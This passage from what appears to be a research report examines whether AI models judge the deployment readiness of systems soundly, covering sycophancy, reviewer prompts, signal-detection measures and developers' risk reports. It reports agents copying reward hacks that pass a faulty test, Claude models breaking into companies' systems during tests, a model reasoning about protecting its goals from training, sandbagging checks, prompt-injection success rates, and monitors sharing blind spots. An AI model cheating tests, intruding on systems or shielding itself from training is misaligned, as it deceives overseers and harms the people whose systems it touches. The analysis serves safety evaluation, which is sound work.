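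All 18 models deferred more when given a task. Some of this could be harmless, as when someone asks for talking points for a debate, so the researchers kept only prompts where the truth clearly mattered. In one example, a doctor asserts that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. "The alarm covers every fault, so write the release summary" is the same kind of request. A good model could write the summary and state that the drift test is missing. The exact scores depend on which model grades the responses, especially for tasks, but the ranking is fairly stable.

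Models comply almost completely when openly asked to argue one side. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions, then asked them to argue for each side. All six argued both sides at nearly full strength, and their arguments showed almost no trace of their own choice. An approval memo written on request is equally poor evidence that the model thinks the controller is ready.

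The models behaved differently when users wanted help thinking through public policy questions. GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models mostly followed the user's leaning, Grok 4.6 pushed its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. "Sycophantic" is therefore too broad a description of current models.

### A reviewer told to approve

A high approval rate may result from the prompt alone. In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) planted faults in automated scientific calculations and used a control program to decide which results to release. In some versions, a language model also had to approve each result. The three open models tested in this role approved all 846 results they reviewed, including 44 invalid ones per model.

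The 846 approvals measure compliance with the prompt, though they look like an extreme case of approving too readily. The program consulted the reviewer only when a result had no failed required check or other unresolved issue, and the prompt told the reviewer to approve in that situation. The reviewers' verdicts were correct 84% of the time only because 84% of the results were valid. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and make no safety claim for the reviewer.

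With an earlier version of the prompt, the reviewer had done the opposite, answering "uncertain" whenever optional checks had not run, so the system released nothing in a pilot without those checks. The researchers then told it that a missing optional check was not a reason to object. The reviewer's original objection had some merit, because running the optional checks on every result in the main experiment eliminated invalid releases, but the objection also blocked good results. To find out whether these models could judge a result, the researchers would have needed a prompt that left the verdict open.

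### Following other agents

Approval can also spread between models when no user wants it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

Working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

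Agents may copy an accepted cheat partly because its acceptance looks like permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included one line noting that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass the test, which may be why many copied rejected cheats. An approval in a safety file gives permission but no such method, so it may affect a reviewer less.

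The experiment is still a reason to hide earlier verdicts from a model until it has given its own. If three reviewers have already approved the insulin controller, a fourth that sees their signatures may assume the organisation accepts the lack of a drift test.

### Crossing the dossier with the user

A better test would vary the evidence and the user's wishes separately. Researchers would use *matched dossiers*, two versions of the same file that differ only in one decisive piece of evidence. A passed drift test would appear in the ready version but not in the unready one. Three users would then ask whether the controller meets the stated standard. One would say nothing more, one would mention hoping to launch on Monday, and one would mention hoping to postpone the launch. None would add any evidence. Each question would go into a fresh conversation, and the model could withhold approval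 or attach conditions.

These approval rates are invented to show how to read the results:

| Dossier | User hopes to postpone | Neutral user | User hopes to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Unready | 15% | 40% | 65% |

The model approves 40% of the unready dossiers without any pressure and 65% under pressure to launch. A company that tested only with eager users would see the 65% and might blame all of it on sycophancy. If it measured only the 25-point increase from pressure, it would miss the larger problem, which is the mistaken approvals the model gives without pressure.

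Pressure to launch also raises approval of ready dossiers from 85% to 95%. But the gap in approval between ready and unready dossiers shrinks from 45 points to 30, so an approval is weaker evidence about the controller. The smaller increase for ready dossiers does not prove that the model resists pressure better when a system is ready, because their approval rate could rise by at most 15 points. A fuller analysis would measure the model's ability to distinguish ready from unready dossiers separately from its general tendency to approve.

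Pradhan and colleagues use similar arithmetic. They estimate the model's own position by averaging the percentages for the two leaning users, and the user's influence by halving the difference between them. For unready dossiers, these estimates are 40% and 25 points. If the supposedly neutral wording had instead produced 55%, researchers should suspect that it contained a hint or that the two users were not equally persuasive.

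Two more versions would cover the remaining causes. In one, the user orders the model to approve. In the other, the test engineer reports that the drift test passed, and a third party makes the same report in a separate conversation, as in BASIL. Researchers should grade the verdict separately from its tone, because a warm reply to an eager user need not be deferential. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compared models' judgments of a user's own account with their judgments of a neutral, third-person version. Models that were about equally independent differed greatly in how receptive they sounded.

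### Why one cure may leave the other problem

Suppose training stopped the user's wishes from influencing the model's answers in the invented example. With eager users, false approvals would fall from 65% to 40%. The remaining 40% come from misreading the dossier, which the training would not correct. With users who hoped to postpone, false approvals would rise from 15% to 40%, because deferring to those users had kept the model from approving some systems it misjudged. A model trained to hold its position might also defend a mistaken approval against someone who points out the missing test.

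Shapira and colleagues found evidence that reducing deference can also make a model less responsive to credible corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it in only 27% of cases, even though half the suggestions were correct, while Sonnet 5 adopted it in 98%. Prompts that discouraged deference to the user also reduced updating on credible sources. In a deployment review, a model with this tendency might dismiss a nurse's credible report that the alarm failed last night.

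A reviewer trained to resist eager users could also still accept a false claim in the dossier because the claim is labelled "verified". In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) identified patterns of internal activity linked to agreeing with a user and to trusting a "verified source". In Qwen3.5, removing the user pattern reduced agreement with a wrong user by 42 percentage points, but agreement with a wrong source by only 11. Two other open models showed a similar separation between the two.

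Both studies found partial overlap between the mechanisms behind these behaviours, though they seem to disagree about whether the behaviours share a mechanism. Removing Qwen3.5's source pattern also reduced agreement with users by 17 points. In each of two small models, Shapira and colleagues selected the 1,000 weights that mattered most for sycophancy. About a third of these were also selected for updating on reliable sources, whereas repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples recovered 70% to 85%. With partial overlap, one intervention could weaken useful updating and still leave much of the deference to sources in place.

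A checklist that makes the model look for the drift test might cut the 40% to 10%, but a user could still order the model to mark the test as passed. A rule outside the model, like the control program that Acharya and colleagues used, can block release regardless of what the model writes.

### Can a question be neutral?

The 40% in the invented table is the false approval rate without *stated* pressure, but the model may still infer what the user wants. People seldom ask for a release review of a system they hope to abandon, and "our controller" suggests that the user helped to build it. Small cues like these can matter. In Vaid's experiment, single agents who saw no teammate's work cheated in 30 of 68 cases when one sentence told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 without that sentence. A sentence such as "Dossiers that pass this review proceed to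 launch" could have a similar effect on a safety reviewer.

Botas and colleagues measured which way their prompts leaned instead of trusting the labels. The prompts written to be neutral averaged 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, so they leaned slightly sceptical. Researchers testing models' verdicts on deployment could ask several people to read each prompt and guess which answer the user wants.

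The dossier itself is harder to make neutral, because the developers who write it usually want approval. They choose which tests to describe first and may call a missing test "planned confirmatory work". Researchers could ask someone with no stake in the launch to put the same facts in a plain table, and ask an opponent of the launch to write a third version. If the model approved 40% of unready systems when given the developers' version but 30% when given the plain table, the developers' presentation would account for ten percentage points of the approval that had seemed to occur without pressure.

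Some differences between the versions would not be errors. Developers have a reason to leave out bad news, so a careful reviewer should trust an unsupported claim less when it comes from them. A model that did this would approve the developers' version less often than the plain table.

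## How well do models judge the readiness of AI systems?

A company that wants to release an AI model writes the safety report, runs most of the tests in it, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It also uses its existing models for part of the review, so a model may be judging evidence about its own successor.

### How developers decide on release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic's own staff were already using the model heavily. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that the model might tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by distorting the results of safety research or planting a flaw in code for a later model to exploit. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The assessment doesn't cover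 honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

The model can do this kind of harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic assesses the two separately, which amounts to

risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

With invented values of 1% and 10%, the risk is 0.1%. But both estimates draw on tests of how well the model can act covertly. If those tests understate its abilities, the model could have concealed bad intentions during the alignment tests and could also slip past the monitors. If each estimate were five times too low, the true risk would be 25 times higher, or 2.5%.

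Anthropic disclosed several gaps. Before training, it checks its training tasks for loopholes that would reward cheating. This check caught many problems but missed some, and Anthropic had not measured how well it worked. The company also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged these errors tolerable for this model but judged that more capable models would need a higher standard. This is an approval with partial safeguards, and limiting access reduced the harm a mistake could do outside the company.

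The rating has since gone up. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026 it was "low rather than very low", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had become less certain after incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating. Raising the rating anyway was reasonable, since such a surprise is a reason for the company to trust its own arguments less.

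An unlisted hazard also undermined an earlier rating. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms, and the company has since revised the report's rating from "very low" to "low". A reviewer could have checked every claim in the report without finding the gap, just as checking the insulin controller's ten listed faults would not reveal that two sisters' sensors could get crossed.

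Standards can change too. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but The Next Web reports that the company's models may already give such people significant help and still fall below the new threshold. A model asked whether its successor "meets the threshold" could correctly answer yes or no, depending on which wording it was given.

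X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model known as Astra, after internal tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. It also reports that later that month OpenAI slowed development because an agent under test had hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, and delayed a model release, citing a safety review. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Here the tests had found a problem, which makes withholding approval easier to justify than when limited tests find none.

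Competition makes waiting look worse to a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces this argument, which Amodei made in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. In the threshold formula, the argument increases D, the loss from withholding a safe system, and so justifies accepting more risk. Calvin had objected, among other things, that Anthropic's current scaling policy drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility and lists costly steps the company has taken for safety, including delaying Mythos. His argument about the frontier may be sound, but any leading developer could make it about itself, so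 a reviewer should ask for evidence before adjusting the threshold.

### What models do in a release review

Developers use models as reviewers largely because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases after the break-ins. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years.

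Models also run the tests. In the automated audit of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic held about 2,600 sessions in which one model tried to draw out bad behaviour and another scored the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that for Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions. These included evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it may be in a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal activity was connected to a concrete choice the model made.

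People usually read only the transcripts that a model flags. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model graded 1,000 transcripts and flagged 20 for people to read, one of which showed possible sandbagging. To find out whether contractors had misused the unfiltered models, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models' safety. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That finding depends on Sonnet 5's screening, because people would probably never have seen a dangerous conversation that it failed to flag.

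Anthropic first disclosed three break-ins after using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Staff came across it while gathering files for an outside reviewer. A much larger search later found all four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that detects a fraction s of such incidents would find all four with probability s⁴, so a search that misses half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time. The result makes such a poor search unlikely but does not rule it out. All four incidents also occurred in tests built by the same partner and involved the same kind of misconfiguration, so the search may be worse at recognising other kinds of incident.

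### Claude's comments on the drafts

Anthropic also asks its models to criticise the documents it writes about them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code for the 24-minute review, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

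Mythos 5 began by noting that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the draft candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. First, one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, letting in some test material. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail. It published the review with the report.

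Mythos Preview had done a similar review of the near-final system card for Opus 4.8. It also judged the draft mostly accurate and suggested three improvements, including acknowledging the lack of a test for training-gaming, where a model behaves well in training to protect its own goals. Models often overlook missing tests like this one. Anthropic later built a test of whether models protect their goals from training, after Mythos 5.2 reasoned about doing so (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). It is unclear whether Mythos Preview's comment influenced that decision.

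These reviews were useful, and more critical than one might expect from a model commenting on its own developer, but the task was easier than judging readiness. The models could compare each draft with the company's internal records, which are close to the complete original that judges lacked when they read clinical notes. A model with those records can find what the company knew and left out, but it is much less likely to find what nobody at the company had noticed, such as the unfiltered platforms before April. Both reviews also found the draft mostly accurate and made three criticisms. That may be the right answer for both drafts, or the models may write roughly the same thing about any competent draft. To find out which, Anthropic would have to show them a seriously misleading draft.

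In both cases the question was whether a document was accurate, and an accurate document can describe a model that isn't ready. The models supplied evidence and comments, and people made the decisions. Mythos 5 noted that raising the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out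 misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and find the argument for it inadequate. Suppose the insulin controller's developers cite 1,000 simulated days without a failure as evidence that it is safe, and a reviewer knows that the pump is too small to deliver a dangerous dose. She agrees that the controller is safe but thinks the developers haven't shown it. If they fit a larger pump, she loses her reason to agree. Similarly, METR's reason for agreeing would disappear as the models became more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the part of its argument that METR found inadequate.

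Anthropic's August report makes eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training that the current models received, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line taken separately. Together, the four lines can make a strong case, but only if they could fail independently. If models were good at hiding their goals, earlier models might have hidden theirs and the alignment assessment might have missed them, which would weaken at least two of the four lines at once. The argument therefore depends heavily on another of the eight claims, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

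METR's other reviews covered a different danger, that AI could speed up or take over research, including AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its rating of "very low". In September, METR made a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 before its release. Two months later, METR again agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, with a reservation, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

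| Review | What METR worked from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The February report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support "very low" |
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of its own | Consistent with "low", according to Anthropic |
| October, misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Risk probably low, but the evidence inadequate |
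| November, automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

Anthropic cites the September assessment as external support. METR based it mostly on Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and had ten business days of access for its own tests. The assessment therefore added an independent judgment but little independent evidence. Anthropic could also review and edit the text. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

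Anthropic says that the risk is low and that it must work faster on safeguards to keep it low. It does not claim that its present methods would be good enough for much more capable models, so the two sides are closer than METR's wording might suggest. They differ more over automated research. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts "low" for misalignment but rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic's August report had put the speed-up at less than two. Mowshowitz complains that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", because staff collect a lot of data and then decide whether it crosses a line, though most of the resulting decisions have been good.

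A model reviewing one of these reports would also need to distinguish whether the risk is low from whether the report shows that it is low. These questions can have different answers. A model that had learned from public discussion that current systems are not catastrophic might say the report shows low risk only because it already believed the risk was low. A user should ask the two questions separately.

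### Does Claude favour Claude?

A model that judges its successor may favour it. Anthropic tested for this bias in the Mythos Preview system card by having Claude models rate transcripts and checking whether the ratings went up when the prompt said Claude had written them. According to *Section 4b*'s summary, the bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, showed more favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

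For the two stronger models, a difference of 0.2 points would matter only when a transcript was very close to the pass mark. But the test measures only the effect of the label, and a judge can be too lenient toward its own model family even when the transcript is unlabelled. Suppose a transcript deserves a 4 because of a serious fault, but the judge misses the fault and gives it 7.0 without the label and 7.1 with it. The test would record a bias of 0.1, although both scores are about three points too high. Model reviewers have also favoured machine-written papers when the text was unlabelled.

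The label test was still worth running because a judge in a release review usually knows whose work it is reading and could favour the work for that reason. The small effect is reassuring on that point, but the test does not show whether related models overlook the same things.

### Shared blind spots

This question arose with Claude Opus 4.8 because its evaluators were largely models from its own family. Opus 4.7, its immediate predecessor, summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts so that Anthropic could look for strange behaviour. In the automated audit, the investigators were Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained to comply with any request. Opus 4.7 also graded how well Opus 4.8 followed the constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Models with similar training may reason in similar ways, so their agreement that a transcript is harmless may reflect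 a shared assumption.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If two judges each miss a share q of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both will miss the same fault with probability

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two judges each miss 20% of the faults and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of the faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12%. These correlations are hypothetical, and nobody seems to know the real one for two Claude models reading a third Claude model's transcripts.

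Anthropic acknowledged that the grades for following the constitution might inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It mainly replied that the self-preference test showed no large effect, which addresses favouritism but not shared assumptions. A better reply is that some of the evaluators were outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran similar audits on fewer scenarios, along with its own tests, and the company Andon Labs tested how the model behaved when running a simulated business. People at Anthropic also read some of the transcripts. The outside work was much smaller than the internal audit, so it is more likely to catch common faults than rare ones.

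Adding judges from other companies would help, though perhaps less than hoped, because nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. A developer also has a practical reason to use its own models, since it can give them confidential transcripts without sending those to a competitor.

The case for Opus 4.8 had another weak point besides models' judgments. Anthropic did not write a new risk report for it because it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, whose risk had already been assessed. Approving a system by comparison saves work and is often sensible, but the new system must be no worse than the old one in every respect that matters. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic discounted. It was also easier to hijack. When an attacker had 200 attempts to plant instructions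 in what the model saw while operating a computer, the attack succeeded 57% of the time with safeguards on, compared with 21% for Mythos Preview. Even a reviewer with no bias toward Claude could miss a difference like this if it accepted the comparison as a whole.

### What a 10% risk estimate leaves out

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the median was 5%, the mean was 16%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

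Kauk does not treat the narrow range of the 241 answers as agreement among independent judgments, since the answers probably reflect training data, including published surveys of experts. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might be because more capable models understand the danger better, but price is a rough measure of capability, and extra reasoning barely changed the estimates.

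A model's answer of 10% doesn't show whether it would approve a release, because the question covers all future AI advances, whereas a release decision depends on how much risk one system adds. In its April report, Anthropic is most concerned about a very large increase in the likelihood of catastrophe, for example by half, which would raise an estimate of 10% to 15%. If releasing a particular model had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to such an increase, the release would add 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000, to the risk. Two reviewers who would both answer 10% in Kauk's survey could disagree about that release. One could find the added risk intolerable given what is at stake, while the other could approve, perhaps because the model would help defend against other dangers or because a competitor was about to release something similar anyway.

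The AI researchers who answered the earlier survey show the same thing. Their average estimate was higher than the models', yet they were still working in the field. In the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, too, models with similar estimates of danger gave quite different recommendations.

Tafveez's experiment comes closer to a release decision, because the models had to choose whether to launch an AI system. But that system was a triage assistant, which is very different from a new frontier model and even more different from the reviewer's own successor. Researchers could partly address this by adapting Anthropic's label test. They could give a model the same release dossier twice, once under its own developer's name and once under a rival's, and ask whether to release the system instead of asking for a score.

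## How can overconfident approval be measured?

A high approval rate alone does not show that a model is overconfident. Most of the systems it reviewed may have been ready to deploy, or the model may be unable to tell good dossiers from bad ones, or it may recognise a danger and tolerate it. No published test appears to separate these explanations for safety dossiers, but researchers have tried most of the parts such a test would need on other tasks.

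### Building the dossiers

Researchers should set the standard and the weight of each error before any model gives a verdict. For the insulin controller, the standard might require passing a test for every listed fault, and a false approval might count as 99 times as bad as a false withholding. A model should then approve only if the chance that the controller fails the standard is below 1%. If researchers chose the weights afterwards, they could pick ones that made a favoured model look good.

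Several experts, working separately, then label each dossier as ready or unready under that standard and name the decisive evidence. The researchers remove that evidence from a ready dossier to make an unready version. The experts should check this version too, because a summary elsewhere in the file may repeat the removed result.

A third version keeps the drift test but omits a report of similar length that the standard doesn't require, such as one on the packaging. Bi and colleagues made a similar control from their accident files. This version shows whether the model reacts to the loss of decisive evidence or only to a shorter file.

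Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asking 44 open models whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation. A humidifier helps in a very dry room and does harm in a dangerously wet one, while the reverse is true of a dehumidifier. The model has to consider the tool and the room together, because neither alone determines the answer.

Evaluators can do the same with dossiers by varying the standard. Suppose the standard for home use requires a waterproofing test, and the one for hospital wards requires a test for interference from other equipment. One dossier lacks the waterproofing test and another lacks the interference test. Each is then ready for only one setting, so a model cannot score well by reacting to the dossier's style, length or missing chapter.

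### Asking the questions

The model receives one dossier per conversation, chooses one of the four verdicts, and states any conditions. The researchers ask several times because a model's answers vary.

Evaluators ask the model in a separate conversation how likely the system is to cause serious harm in its first year of use. If the model gave this estimate alongside its verdict on deployment, it might choose a probability that justified the verdict.

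They also ask both "Is the controller ready for use?" and "Is the controller unfit for use?" A reviewer who wants to approve answers yes to the first and no to the second. With only the first question, a model that tends to answer "no" to any question would look cautious.

### Discernment and lean

Two models can have similar accuracy but need opposite corrections. Dong and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini on a test of when to use a tool. Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

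*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two problems. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well a reviewer tells ready systems from unready ones. The *criterion*, c, measures the reviewer's overall lean. If R is the approval rate for ready dossiers and U the rate for unready ones, then

d′ = z(R) − z(U)

c = −½ [z(R) + z(U)].

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.40) is about −0.25. A d′ of zero means the model approves ready and unready dossiers equally often. A negative c means it leans toward approval, and a positive c means it leans against it.

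Applied to the invented results of the crossed test, the formulas give:

| User | Ready approved | Unready approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes to postpone | 75% | 15% | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Neutral | 85% | 40% | 1.29 | −0.39 |
| Hopes to launch | 95% | 65% | 1.26 | −1.02 |

Pressure to launch made the model more likely to approve any dossier but hardly changed d′, which measures how well it tells the dossiers apart. The gap between the two approval rates narrowed from 45 points to 30 mostly because approval rose overall, so the narrower gap doesn't indicate much loss of judgement.

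How far the model should lean toward approving or withholding depends on how harmful each error is. If half the dossiers are ready, the best criterion is ln(H/D) / d′, where H is the harm from a false approval and D is the harm from a false withholding. With d′ at 1.29 and H = 9D, the criterion is 1.70, and the model should approve about 15% of the ready dossiers and 1% of the unready ones. With H = 99D, the criterion is 3.56, and the model should approve fewer than one in 500 of the ready dossiers. At that ratio, a stricter prompt would only turn a model that approves recklessly into one that almost never approves anything. To be useful, the model would have to get better at distinguishing ready dossiers from unready ones.

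### What a prompt can change

System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes, seem to change a model's bias toward answering or refusing more reliably than its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Compared with prompts that stressed answering, prompts that stressed refusing moved the criterion, which measures bias, toward refusal in every model, by 0.25 on average. Telling models to answer only when the evidence supported it did not make them better at telling the requests apart. Average d′, which measures that ability, was 2.25 under those prompts and 2.46 under prompts that stressed answering.

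Those two differences, 0.25 and 0.21, are similar in size. The case for treating lean as the main effect is that it changed more consistently, while d′ rose in some models and fell in others. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more without reliably helping them tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Refusing a request is quite different from withholding approval of a device. The three newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

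*Represented but misread* (2026) found much the same in a different set of judgements. Attempts to bias the models reliably shifted the criterion in all 14 comparisons where no condition had pushed nearly all the answers one way, but they reliably shifted d′ in only three of those comparisons. The researchers conclude that the criterion is a property of the model and its prompt together. A company should therefore measure it with the exact prompt its reviewers will use.

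A measurement from another task can't replace a direct measurement of approval. Dong and colleagues found that a model's criterion on their tool questions did not consistently predict its criterion on other tests. With extended reasoning switched off, 18 of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well said yes to acting less often than the evidence warranted, which is another reason to doubt that models are too ready to approve in general.

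Some of that caution was only a tendency to answer "no". Dong and colleagues separated this tendency from real caution by reversing the question, and the same calculation works for approvals. Suppose a model's c is 0.1 when the question is "Is the controller ready?" and −0.9 when it is "Is the controller unfit?" The average, −0.4, is the model's lean toward approval, and half the difference, 0.5, is its tendency to answer "no". With d′ at 1.29, this model would approve about 23% of unready dossiers under the first wording and 60% under the second. In four of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested this way, the tendency to answer "no" accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution, while the other twelve were still cautious after it was removed.

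The simple formula for d′ assumes that a model's impressions of ready and unready dossiers are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on factual questions and found unequal spreads. If the spreads were equal, plotting z(R) against z(U) as the lean changes would give a line with a slope of 1, but the measured slopes were 0.52 to 0.84. At a slope of 0.6, a model might start by approving 85% of ready dossiers and 40% of unready ones. If it then became lenient enough to approve 65% of unready dossiers, its d′ would drop from 1.29 to 1.03, even though its discernment hadn't changed. Researchers can check for unequal spreads by collecting graded answers, from "certainly unready" to "certainly ready", and plotting the whole line.

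### Scoring the probabilities

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the systems it gives a 10% chance of failure do fail. Researchers can't check this with invented dossiers, because an invented system has no real outcome. One solution is to take real dossiers, remove from each a test report whose result the researchers know, and ask the model how likely the system is to fail that test.

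The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Lower is better. Suppose three of ten alarms failed the hidden test:

| Model's probability of failure | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% for every alarm | 0.27 |
| 30% for every alarm | 0.21 |
| 60% for the three that failed, 10% for the rest | 0.06 |

The model that gave every alarm a 5% chance of failure was overconfident and scored worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%. The model that always answered 30% was perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between alarms. The model with the best score was not well calibrated, because every alarm it put at 60% failed, but it separated the bad alarms from the good ones. The Brier score thus mixes calibration with discernment. Cacioli similarly criticizes other common calibration scores for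 mixing discernment with a general tendency to sound sure. Researchers should report calibration and discernment separately.

Calibration is hardest to check for the low failure probabilities that matter most in high-stakes systems. If a model estimates a 1% chance of failure for each of 100 systems and none fails, the true average rate could still be as high as about 3%, the 95% confidence limit under the rule of three. A reviewer with a 1% threshold needs several hundred such cases to tell whether the model's estimate is too low.

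Asking a model to estimate the probability of harm can distinguish overconfidence from tolerance of risk. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of serious harm is 1%, and experts put the chance for the unready controller at 10%. A model that estimates 0.5% and approves is overconfident, because it applies the right threshold to an estimate that is too low. A model that estimates 10% and approves has the right estimate but tolerates too much risk. Better evidence or calibration training might help the overconfident model, while the tolerant one needs a firmer rule for approval. A test that counted only verdicts would miss the error of a model that estimates 0.5% but correctly withholds approval.

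### Dangerous overconfidence

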